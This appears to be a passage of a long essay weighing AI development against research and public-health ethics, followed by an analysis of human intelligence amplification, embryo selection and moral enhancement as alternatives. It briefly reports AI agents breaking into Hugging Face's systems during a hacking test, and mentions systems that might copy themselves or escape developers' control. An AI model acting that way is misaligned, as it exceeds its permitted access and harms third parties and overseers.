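In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, in a trial over Nazi medical experiments and killings. Their judgment included ten conditions for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Subjects must also be free to leave, and the experimenter must stop if injury or death becomes likely.

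The fifth condition of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that doctors expect to kill or disable people, except "perhaps" where the doctors are also subjects. AI developers are in that position, because a system that killed everyone would kill them too. But even under this exception, the Code still requires the other subjects' consent.

The United States was breaking these rules at the time. In 1932 its Public Health Service had begun following 399 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, along with 201 men who didn't have it. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers kept the men from getting it. The study went on until 1972, when the Associated Press exposed it. By then at least 28 of the men, and perhaps as many as 100, had died of syphilis.

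In 1974 Congress made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on people and set up a commission to identify ethical principles for such research. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. A federal regulation called the Common Rule now puts them into practice. The United States has about 2,300 registered boards, according to Godwin's *Non Compos Machinae*. A study can't start without a board's approval, and the board can stop it if the risks change. Godwin contrasts this with Tesla's release of its driver-assistance software, which no such board could block.

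### Is releasing AI an experiment?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that AI developers are experimenting on humanity without its consent. He thinks they couldn't get valid consent even if they asked, because nobody can tell people what a superintelligence would do. Like Gebru and Torres, he argues that nobody can fully test a general system. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) he compared building one to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and called for a permanent ban.

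Others make the same complaint without the theory. Jacob Coxon accused his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Altman has come close to accepting that description. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

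The first people to take a new drug can validly consent without knowing what it will do to them, because the researchers tell them its effects are unknown, give them a small dose and let them leave the trial. Yampolskiy's claim that consent is impossible therefore goes too far. The stronger objection to AI developers is that most of the people at risk have not volunteered and can't opt out.

Under American law, a commercial release usually isn't an experiment on people. The Common Rule applies to studies that seek general knowledge about human subjects, and mainly to those with federal funding. *ESR* (2021) points out that review boards therefore treat work on an algorithm as outside their remit, even if it puts society at risk. It proposes a separate review of the risks to society, and Stanford has made such a review a condition of some AI grants.

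Companies can also study people without ethics review. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether seeing more cheerful or gloomier posts would change what they wrote. Cornell University's review board decided it didn't need to review the Cornell researchers' part because Facebook had run the experiment. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) says that deciding who counts as a participant is a central challenge for the field, and finds that few AI papers involving people report standard ethical practices.

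The moral question is harder. Developers learn about their systems by releasing them, and Häggström notes that people keep finding new abilities in a model for months afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though its own report said that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

Häggström compares this with the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded in a report that this was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test, so we can't use it to judge how worried anyone was on the day. But the comparison is fair in that a small group made a decision about everyone's survival without asking them.

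Tuskegee is a poor comparison because the researchers there lied to sick men and kept a cure from them, while most people who use a chatbot know what they are using. A closer match occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, this happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The test was an experiment by any ordinary definition, and it harmed a company that had no part in it.

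The objection doesn't depend on whether a release counts as an experiment. A drunk driver has no right to endanger pedestrians, even though he isn't conducting an experiment. Calling a release an experiment is useful mainly because it gives the developer further duties, such as watching for harm and being ready to stop.

### The veto problem

If everyone had to consent, one refusal would be enough to stop a project. Suppose that each of N people independently has a small chance ε of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is

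(1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN)

If each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 3,000. Unanimous agreement on fluoridation would be even less likely in a town of 10,000 where each resident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, adds that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent, because some people can't opt out. A strict rule would therefore have forbidden railways, power stations and most compulsory vaccination campaigns. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risk, in elections where AI is a central issue.

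The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a more detailed replacement in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits, which fits advanced AI well. Society can't learn about such a technology without introducing it, so he asks when that kind of social experiment is acceptable, and lists 16 conditions. These are the ones that matter most for AI:

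| Van de Poel's condition, in brief | Release of a leading AI model |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Partly met: laboratory tests come first but can't cover every use |
| Somebody monitors the effects and is able and willing to stop | Partly met: companies watch their own services and have paused some work, but can't monitor copies of published weights |
| Developers contain the risks and scale up deliberately | Left mostly to the companies, which are competing |
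| A democratically legitimate body approves | Not met for the decision to build superintelligence |
| People can influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Users can stop using a product, but bystanders can't avoid its effects |
| Harm is reversible, or the victims receive compensation | Possible for many ordinary harms, impossible for extinction |

This standard is more useful than requiring each person's consent because it distinguishes between technologies that a consent rule would treat alike. Fluoridation does fairly well, since councils vote on it, scientists monitor it and cities can stop it. A chatbot with modest abilities might also pass. A system that could escape its developers' control would fail, no matter how many people had voted for it, because they couldn't be sure of containing it, stopping it or reversing its effects.

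### The Covid comparison

Opponents of new AI rules have a more recent public-health precedent in mind, the Covid pandemic. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with the threats from AI, and the subheading warns against rushed regulation. He thinks it is a mistake to regulate AI as a single technology, because it is a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine and national security. He counts Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as an ally, but she wants more regulation than he does. In *Slippery slop*, Khan proposes to start by enforcing existing laws, but says Congress will also need to legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems and independent supervision.

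Townhall's *Enough of This Neurosis* (2026) is blunter, calling the response to Covid a hysterical overreaction that did far more lasting damage than the virus. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* similarly contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people with Covid's death toll of 7 million over three years. The prediction was much closer than this comparison suggests, because 7 million is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, despite the restrictions and the vaccines.

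Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes a better argument, which is that states acting to prevent a catastrophe stop learning from their mistakes because they can call failures necessary and invoke security to hide the harm. The institute is a long-standing critic of lockdowns, but events during the Covid-19 pandemic partly support its argument. England's first lockdown took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons didn't debate the regulations until 4 May. Many American schools stayed closed well into 2021, after others had reopened safely, and their pupils fell behind.

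Courts eventually imposed limits. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring some 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests, because Congress hadn't clearly given the workplace-safety agency that power. On the same day it allowed a vaccine mandate for staff at health facilities that receive federal money.

Covid can also serve as the opposite warning. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay, reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer began a widely read warning about AI this year by asking readers to think of February 2020, when most people had no idea how much their lives were about to change.

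Lind's reliance on existing law has a weakness that Covid doesn't reveal, which is that liability and criminal law mostly act after somebody has suffered harm. New regulation tends to be late as well. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, the Los Angeles Times notes, but federal rules on coal dust came only in 1969. Society can survive that kind of delay with most products, but Yampolskiy objects in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that with superintelligence "we don't get a second chance". If he is right, liability law would be useless after a failure because nobody would be left to sue.

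Critics of lockdown can reply that outside review would matter even more for a halt on AI than it did for Covid. During the pandemic, officials could count deaths every week and adjust the rules, however slowly they did so. A halt on AI would produce no such figures, so a government would find it easy to keep an unnecessary one going.

### What laboratories and governments would have to do

Under the public-health standard, an AI laboratory could not authorise itself to put the public at risk. It would need a law allowing the release, evidence checked by independent testers, and benefits proportionate to the danger. Häggström says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

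The limit would also have to cover the combined risk of multiple releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at n = 35.

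Research ethics would require the laboratory to try new systems on informed volunteers first and to keep the risk away from everyone else. An outside board would need the power to refuse a trial. For risks that nobody can confine to volunteers, a democratic decision would have to replace individual consent. The sterilisation laws showed that a majority vote isn't sufficient, so some protections for individuals have to hold whatever the majority wants.

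A government imposing a halt would have to meet the *Jacobson* conditions too. It would need to publish its evidence of danger and get authority from the legislature, and companies would need a way to appeal. The halt should cover only what is dangerous, which would probably mean restricting the training of the most capable systems and leaving ordinary medical software alone. It should also lapse unless the legislature renews it.

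A government that forbids an activity has less to justify under research ethics than under public-health ethics. Researchers need consent to expose people to a risk but not to spare them one, which is why a review board can stop a drug trial without permission from the patients who were hoping for the drug. During an epidemic, people die while the authorities wait, so public-health officials need as much justification to withhold a vaccine as to require one. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases soon will want a halt to AI development judged by the public-health standard, because it counts the deaths from delay.

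## Raising human intelligence as an alternative to superhuman AI

Halting AI development could mean losing cures that AI might bring. Some advocates of a halt propose making humans smart enough to find those cures themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they explain how humanity might use the time.

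Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle but that researchers today can't tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. Alchemists were in the same position when they felt close to turning lead into gold. In most sciences, failed experiments expose such mistakes without doing too much harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first mistake with a superintelligence to kill everyone. They want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein, who would catch their own wishful thinking and be right when they felt sure. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that researchers without such an upgrade could work for a hundred years and still pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution".

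The argument has six steps, and each needs its own assumption:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Researchers can't align a superintelligence at present | Alignment is extremely hard, and there is no second try |
| They can't leave the problem to AI | An AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer |
| Much cleverer people might solve it | Researchers lack intelligence more than they lack time, money or honesty |
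| Those people would use the solution well | Raising intelligence leaves ordinary human motives in place |
| Biologists can produce such people | Some method gives far larger gains than any so far |
| AI waits for them | Governments can keep up a halt for decades |

Enhancing humans resembles the plan it would replace, since both hand the problem to a more intelligent successor. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans come "pre-aligned", because a modestly enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, while an AI may give friendly answers without having anything similar. That is plausible for somebody slightly cleverer than Einstein, but ordinary human motives include ambition and greed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, and would start with visibly kind people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.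 But nobody has a test of kindness that is reliable when candidates know how much power depends on passing it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to genetics, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that human intelligence amplification would lower existential risk even if nobody ever solved alignment. He says he partly takes Yudkowsky's word for this, but he also applies the "reversal test", which Nick Bostrom helped devise. He reasons that the world presumably wouldn't be safer from AI if everybody were less intelligent, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest one, so a higher level is probably safer. Benson-Tilsen says this isn't a proof, and he has pointed out its main weakness, which is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do damage.

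He also expects that raising human intelligence would weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, fewer people would risk building a machine to do it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, makes the same point and adds that smarter people might write better treaties. But companies want AGI partly because software is cheap to copy and can run continuously, and raising human intelligence would not change that.

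Another of his reasons is that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm, so extra intelligence should help beneficial projects more than harmful ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. The example works for surgery because the harm takes no skill, but building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of it.

### Iodine, schooling and lead

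Iodised salt produced one well-documented gain in human intelligence. A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop, and in parts of the United States the soil and water contained very little. Iodised salt went on sale across the country in 1924. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) compared people born just before and just after that date, in naturally iodine-poor and iodine-rich places. Army doctors in the First World War had recorded which recruits had goitre, a swelling of the neck caused by iodine deficiency, and these records showed where the shortage was worst.

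Iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most deficient quarter of the population. Even if the other three quarters gained nothing, the national average would have risen by nearly 4 points. The 15-point figure is less exact than it sounds, because the researchers had no IQ scores for individual soldiers in the Second World War and inferred the gain from who got into the Army Air Forces, which took recruits with higher test scores. Deaths from thyroid disease also rose sharply, mostly among older people in deficient areas, because a thyroid that has adapted to a shortage can overreact to a sudden supply. *When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) found that incomes rose by 11% among people exposed to iodised salt before birth, largely because of gains by young women.

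Schooling works too. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, as *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports. The size depends on how researchers measured it:

| Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 points |
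| Pupils before and after a law made them stay longer | 2.06 points |
| People with more and less education, allowing for an earlier test score | 1.20 points |

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions the smallest figure, which it treats as the effect of higher education. An early IQ test is an imperfect measure, so two people with the same score may already differ in ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university. The other comparisons don't have this problem, because a birthday or a change in the law decides who gets more schooling. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different districts. The records of more than 100,000 men who later took the army's test suggest a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

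It isn't clear that schooling raises intelligence in general. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed about 1,100 Scots whom researchers had tested at 11 and again at around 70. Education seemed to have improved particular skills without raising the general factor, *g*. Pupils still benefit from reasoning better, but a plan to raise human intelligence instead of building superhuman AI needs people who can solve problems nobody has taught them to solve.

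In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) directly compared the effects of schooling and genes in 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. They found that two years of school made more difference than a higher polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up many small genetic effects. This shows that schooling can do more than selecting on the polygenic scores then available. It doesn't show that schooling matters more than heredity, because those scores capture only part of what people inherit.

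Some cheap work of this kind remains. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) told him that a charity campaigning against lead in paint and other products can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. He welcomed this but replied that the same lead can be removed only once. His reply is fair, and it also applies to iodine. These measures prevent poisoning or a poor diet from reducing people's abilities, so they help most at the bottom of the range of intelligence. Extra iodine would do nothing for a well-fed physicist, and Yudkowsky's plan depends on people whose intelligence is beyond the top of the current range.

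Raising intelligence beyond the top of the human range may be hard for an evolutionary reason, which *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also by Benson-Tilsen, calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain would have made our ancestors cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Any further gain must therefore have a drawback or be out of evolution's reach. Gains are still possible because evolution favoured people who left descendants, not people who could do mathematics, and because a brain that burns more energy is less of a burden now that food is easier to get.

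### Attempts to select the clever

In 1921 Lewis Terman, whose test established the IQ scale, began selecting about 1,500 very bright Californian children, nearly all with IQs of at least 135. He and his successors followed them for the rest of their lives. They did well, and about two-thirds earned a degree at a time when few Americans did. But many came from prosperous families, and Terman compromised the study by writing them letters of recommendation.

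None of the children in Terman's group won a Nobel Prize. His team had tested and rejected two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who each later won the prize in physics. Laureates are so rare that a group of 1,500 clever children would probably include none, so this story doesn't show that IQ is worthless, though people often tell it for that purpose. Terman's colleague Melita Oden later made a more informative comparison between the 100 most successful men in the group and the 100 least successful. Their childhood IQs were fairly close, and the successful men stood out more for persistence and confidence. Above a certain IQ, then, something else seems to decide what people achieve. Terman only found children who were already clever, so his project provides no evidence about how to make anyone cleverer.

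Shockley, who spent his later years promoting eugenics, was the only laureate who publicly admitted donating sperm to the Repository for Germinal Choice. Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from plastic spectacle lenses, opened this "Nobel" sperm bank in California around 1980. No woman had a child by a laureate, and Graham soon turned to younger scientists and other successful men. The bank had produced a little over 200 children by the time it closed in 1999, but nobody tested them systematically.

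The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives a rough estimate of the gain. A donor with an IQ of 145 is 45 points above average, but he is only one of two parents, so S is 22.5. With a heritability of 0.5, his children would average about 11 points more than those of an average donor. That is a large gain for a family, but 200 such children made no measurable difference in a country with around 4 million births a year.

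In 1983 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained that educated women were having too few children and warned that the nation's talent would shrink. In 1984 his government gave the children of graduate mothers priority for school places if the family had three or more children. It also offered poorly educated women S$10,000 to be sterilised after their first or second child. Many graduates themselves found the policy insulting. The ruling party's vote share fell by about 13 percentage points in that December's election, partly because of the policy, and the government dropped the school priority in 1985.

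The scheme was too short to have any measurable effect on intelligence, and a longer one would have raised it very little. A generous estimate would assume that 5% of mothers were graduates, that they and their husbands averaged 15 IQ points more than other parents, and that the scheme raised their births by a fifth. Graduates would then be 5.9% of mothers, the average for all parents would rise by 0.14 points, and at a heritability of 0.5 the next generation would gain 0.07 points. Iodised salt raised IQ by about fifty times as much, without causing similar offence.

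### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Embryo selection avoids the sperm bank's need for exceptional strangers, because parents choose among their own embryos. The average gain in IQ from implanting the embryo with the highest polygenic score is roughly

gain ≈ E(n) × r × 15/√2

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The correlation between the score and IQ is r, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 is there because the genetic variance among embryos from the same parents is, on average, half that of the population, so their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

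For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, r is √0.05, or about 0.22, and the gain is about 3.7 points. Better scores and more embryos both help, but with diminishing returns:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% of variance | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the estimates that made embryo selection well known among people worried about AI. They expected a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos and 18.8 from the best of 100. These figures match the last column, so Shulman and Bostrom were in effect assuming a score that explains half the variance. That was a reasonable guess about the eventual limit, but some readers took the estimates as a forecast of what clinics would soon offer.

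The 3.7-point estimate is also too high for a score of that quality. A polygenic score partly reflects the home that educated parents provide, which would be the same for all the embryos. Sibling studies have found that scores for education and intelligence can lose up to about half their predictive power within families. If r falls by a third, the gain from ten embryos is 2.4 points. Many couples also get fewer than ten usable embryos, and the best-scoring one may fail to implant. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from real people's genomes and put the likely gain at about 2.5 points.

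A family also can't count on getting the average gain. Siblings often differ by 10 points or more for reasons the score doesn't capture. Even with the full 3.7 points, the chosen child would have only about a 60% chance of being cleverer than a randomly picked sibling from the same batch, compared with 50% by chance.

Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, has claimed a larger gain. In secret recordings reported by the *Guardian* in October 2024, the company said that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that explains about 14% of the variance between siblings. Scores have improved since those that explained 5%, but much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. The first baby chosen by polygenic score was born in 2020, so nobody can yet test whether such children grow up more intelligent.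 The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that this kind of screening wasn't ready for clinical use.

If every parent selected embryos for IQ, a gain of 3.7 points would raise the share of people with IQs above 145 from about 0.13% to 0.3%. But if only the American parents who already use IVF did so, the national average would rise by about a tenth of a point.

None of this would produce a researcher more capable than Einstein. Benson-Tilsen wants "strong" amplification, of 30 to 50 IQ points, through what he calls reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. One method is to select an embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its stem cells, combine them and select again, which fits several generations into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Biologists have bred mice from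 eggs grown from stem cells, but they haven't yet made human eggs or sperm this way that are safe to use. Other methods would edit many genes at once, which would conflict with the bans on germline editing.

Enthusiasts sometimes make much larger claims. In the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an entrepreneur who works on gene editing claimed that existing human genes could give somebody a predicted IQ of about 1,700. Figures like this come from adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Suppose that 20,000 variants each raise IQ by the same small amount, and that each is present in half of all gene copies. A person then has 20,000 favourable copies on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so somebody with all 40,000 would be 200 standard deviations above average. But this calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range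 of any person who has ever lived. The same entrepreneur soon conceded that an IQ of 1,700 might not mean anything, and that the birth canal limits the size of a baby's skull. He also pointed out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Selection can change a trait that much, but it can also cause health problems, as it has in these chickens.

### Twenty years to grow up

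A child whose parents choose an embryo this year will be a young adult in the late 2040s. Forecasts of AGI span roughly the same period. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when that child would be five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date, using a stricter definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. The child would then be 23 and perhaps starting a doctorate.

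Strong amplification would take longer. Benson-Tilsen has guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make it technically possible within 5 or 10 years. Even then, the first such children would reach 20 in the 2050s.

In a 2026 *FAQ* about this objection, he concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that it will. He thinks today's systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had written, and that they still lag well behind humans at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. This was easier to believe before companies began claiming that their models had produced new mathematical results, although he could reply that strength in mathematics doesn't show that a system can learn from few examples or form new concepts.

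His main reply is about probability. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that enhanced people would end the danger after 50 years. If funding brought that date forward to year 40, the chance of extinction would fall by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 5 percentage points

With a 10% yearly risk, the gain is still about 1 percentage point, which he rightly says is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed and that money spent now could save a full decade. If enhanced people had a one-in-five chance of success, the 5-point gain would shrink to 1 point and the 1-point gain to 0.2.

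In the same model, humanity has a 13% chance of lasting 40 years at a 5% yearly risk. If a halt cut the risk to 1% a year, the chance would rise to 67%. That gain of 54 percentage points is about ten times what the earlier arrival of the enhanced people would add. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a halt has to come first. They write that enhancing people won't save anyone if the next breakthrough in AI comes within a few years, and that it can't run alongside an AI race.

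Benson-Tilsen answers that a halt needs a purpose. If nobody works on a lasting solution during it, he says, it is like bailing out a boat without patching the hull. That is a good reason to start the research early, but it doesn't make a halt of several decades more likely, and Joe Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain one that long. A halt of a few years would end while the children were still too young to contribute.

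Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but nobody knows how to do it. Possible methods include drugs, brain implants and gene editing in living brains, and Benson-Tilsen expects these to be slow as well. Each experiment on an adult brain would take months or years and yield one result, whereas researchers can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying people who are already alive. Adult brains are also less flexible, and the skull and blood vessels keep most treatments out. He says he would probably switch to adult methods if somebody funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

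### Genomic liberty and liberal eugenics

Benson-Tilsen's moral principle, which he calls "genomic liberty", is that parents, not the state, should be free to make genetic choices for their future children. He describes this as deeply opposed to eugenics. He also rejects paying certain kinds of people to have children or not to, which rules out Singapore's scheme. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests that someone has already decided what counts as better.

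The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended a similar view in his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics* and kept the word "eugenics". He argued that the old eugenics was wrong because states imposed a single ideal on everyone, while parents choosing freely would follow many different ideals.

The liberal version removes the coercion, as long as the rule holds. The genetics is also much better than it was under the sterilisation laws, although some sellers claim more than it supports. Classification remains a problem. Benson-Tilsen includes judgement, creativity and empathy in his definition of intelligence, but he admits that in practice the word will mean IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase.

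Benson-Tilsen's reason for wanting the technology creates a further difficulty. Someone who wants many more geniuses in order to save the world is trying to improve the population, unlike parents who want a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen recognises this and calls for a "motivational firewall", so that nobody uses the benefit to humanity to pressure parents. The firewall would be hardest to maintain when the danger looked most urgent. A government that believed its survival depended on clever children would be reasoning much as Justice Holmes did when he approved the sterilisation of Carrie Buck, and would have similar excuses for overriding people's choices.

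Pressure on parents can come from doctors and social attitudes as well as from governments. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that when parents reject a possible child because of one predicted trait, they let that trait stand for the whole person. She didn't want to ban testing, but she objected to a society in which doctors offer it as the obvious thing to do and treat disability mainly as a misfortune to prevent. Choosing between embryos by predicted IQ extends that attitude to people who aren't disabled.

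Some defenders of reproductive choice argue that parents have a duty to use it. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Robert Sparrow replied that, in an unjust society, this would mean choosing whatever that society rewards, including the sex and skin colour that face the least discrimination. Parents choosing freely would then produce much the same result as a state imposing one ideal.

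A remark by Yudkowsky shows how quickly permission can turn into a duty. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Émile Torres quotes him wondering whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once "transhuman" ones were possible. Yudkowsky compared it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". Torres calls his wider vision "digital eugenics" because it looks forward to superior digital beings replacing our species. One can reject that vision and still support making a few researchers cleverer, so the remark doesn't make that proposal wrong. But it is good evidence for Asch's worry, because it treats most people alive today as a defect that parents should avoid.

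Inequality is the most practical objection. Selection costs thousands of dollars on top of IVF, and most polygenic scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and work less well for everyone else. A reader of *New cause area* also warned that societies tend to mistreat groups they regard as genetically inferior. He suggested that if Bulgaria took up enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would soon look down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, legal and available to all, starting in a liberal democracy. He isn't very worried about a divided society, because he expects the children to vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others.

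Whether he is right depends on the size of the gain. If selection adds 3.7 IQ points, a randomly chosen selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected one about 57% of the time, and nobody would notice the difference in a classroom. With a gain of 30 points, the figure would be about 92%, and people would notice. So his reassurance holds for existing technology, but his plan for reducing the risk from AI requires technology that produces gains large enough to notice.

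### Would cleverer people build dangerous AI sooner?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen sets out the case against human intelligence amplification (HIA), which he supports. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which means large training runs that build on proven ideas, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ones. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue work most. Blue work would also be the hardest to stop under a halt, because it needs little more than talented people and ordinary computers, while Red work needs data centres that a government can find.

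Raising human intelligence would help regulation much less than it would help AI capabilities research. Explaining the danger to voters and negotiating treaties takes patience and time, and most of the people who have to be persuaded would not be enhanced. Alignment may also benefit less than capabilities research, where people can see at once whether an idea works and many teams can try different ideas in parallel. Alignment researchers can run fewer useful experiments, and their work may depend more on humility and persistence, which IQ tests don't measure.

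Raising human intelligence wouldn't help if it sped up alignment and the rest of AI research equally. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40. If cleverer people doubled the speed of both, the AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20. The AI would still come first, and 10 years sooner. In this example, enhanced people would improve the odds only if they sped up alignment more than twice as much as the rest of AI research, or if a halt held back the rest.

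Benson-Tilsen hopes cleverer people would mostly choose the right side. He thinks sufficiently clever AI developers would see that they were building something lethal, just as someone who understands exponential growth well is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. If nearly all the cleverest people said so, their colleagues would find it harder to continue.

The evidence so far on whether smarter people would judge the risk from AI well isn't encouraging. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers pointed out that there must be millions of people with IQs above 145, and that almost none of them are doing anything about that risk. Benson-Tilsen answered that how well enhanced people would judge it was probably the question most likely to change his mind. The history of eugenics should add to his doubts. Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher were among the most gifted scientists of their time,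 and both supported eugenics. Shockley helped to invent the transistor and then spent years on theories of racial inferiority.

Benson-Tilsen also considers the objection that raising IQ alone would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares it to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. One reader of *New cause area* imagined a philanthropic programme that would offer free cognitive upgrades to people who also chose moral upgrades, but admitted it was hard to say who should define moral improvement.

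## Changing human morality to make powerful technology safe

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science was giving people the means to destroy the world faster than their morals were improving, and that raising intelligence before improving morals could add to the danger. They wanted scientists to look urgently for drugs, genetic changes or other biological ways to make people behave better. They expanded the argument in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*.

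In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human motives still suit the conditions in which they evolved. For most of our history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. We care strongly about family and neighbours and much less about foreigners or future generations, whom modern technology can easily harm. Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

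They wrote mainly about weapons and the environment. AI appears once in the 2011 article, in a list of technologies that could let perhaps millions of people destroy life on Earth. Their premises fit AI unevenly:

| Premise | Weapons and climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human motives suit small groups | People fear foreigners and neglect the distant effects of their emissions | Developers and governments may care too little about people outside their company or country |
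| Great harm is easier than equal good | Releasing a virus takes less skill than developing a vaccine | True of misusing a finished system, but building one takes great skill |
| Technology lets a few people harm millions | A few states have nuclear weapons, and far more people may be able to make biological ones | True if capable systems become cheap or their weights leak |
| Somebody will want to do it | Needed for a terrorist attack, but not for climate change | Not needed for an accident |
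| Moral education works too slowly | Morals have improved far less than technology since Socrates | The same, perhaps with only years to spare |

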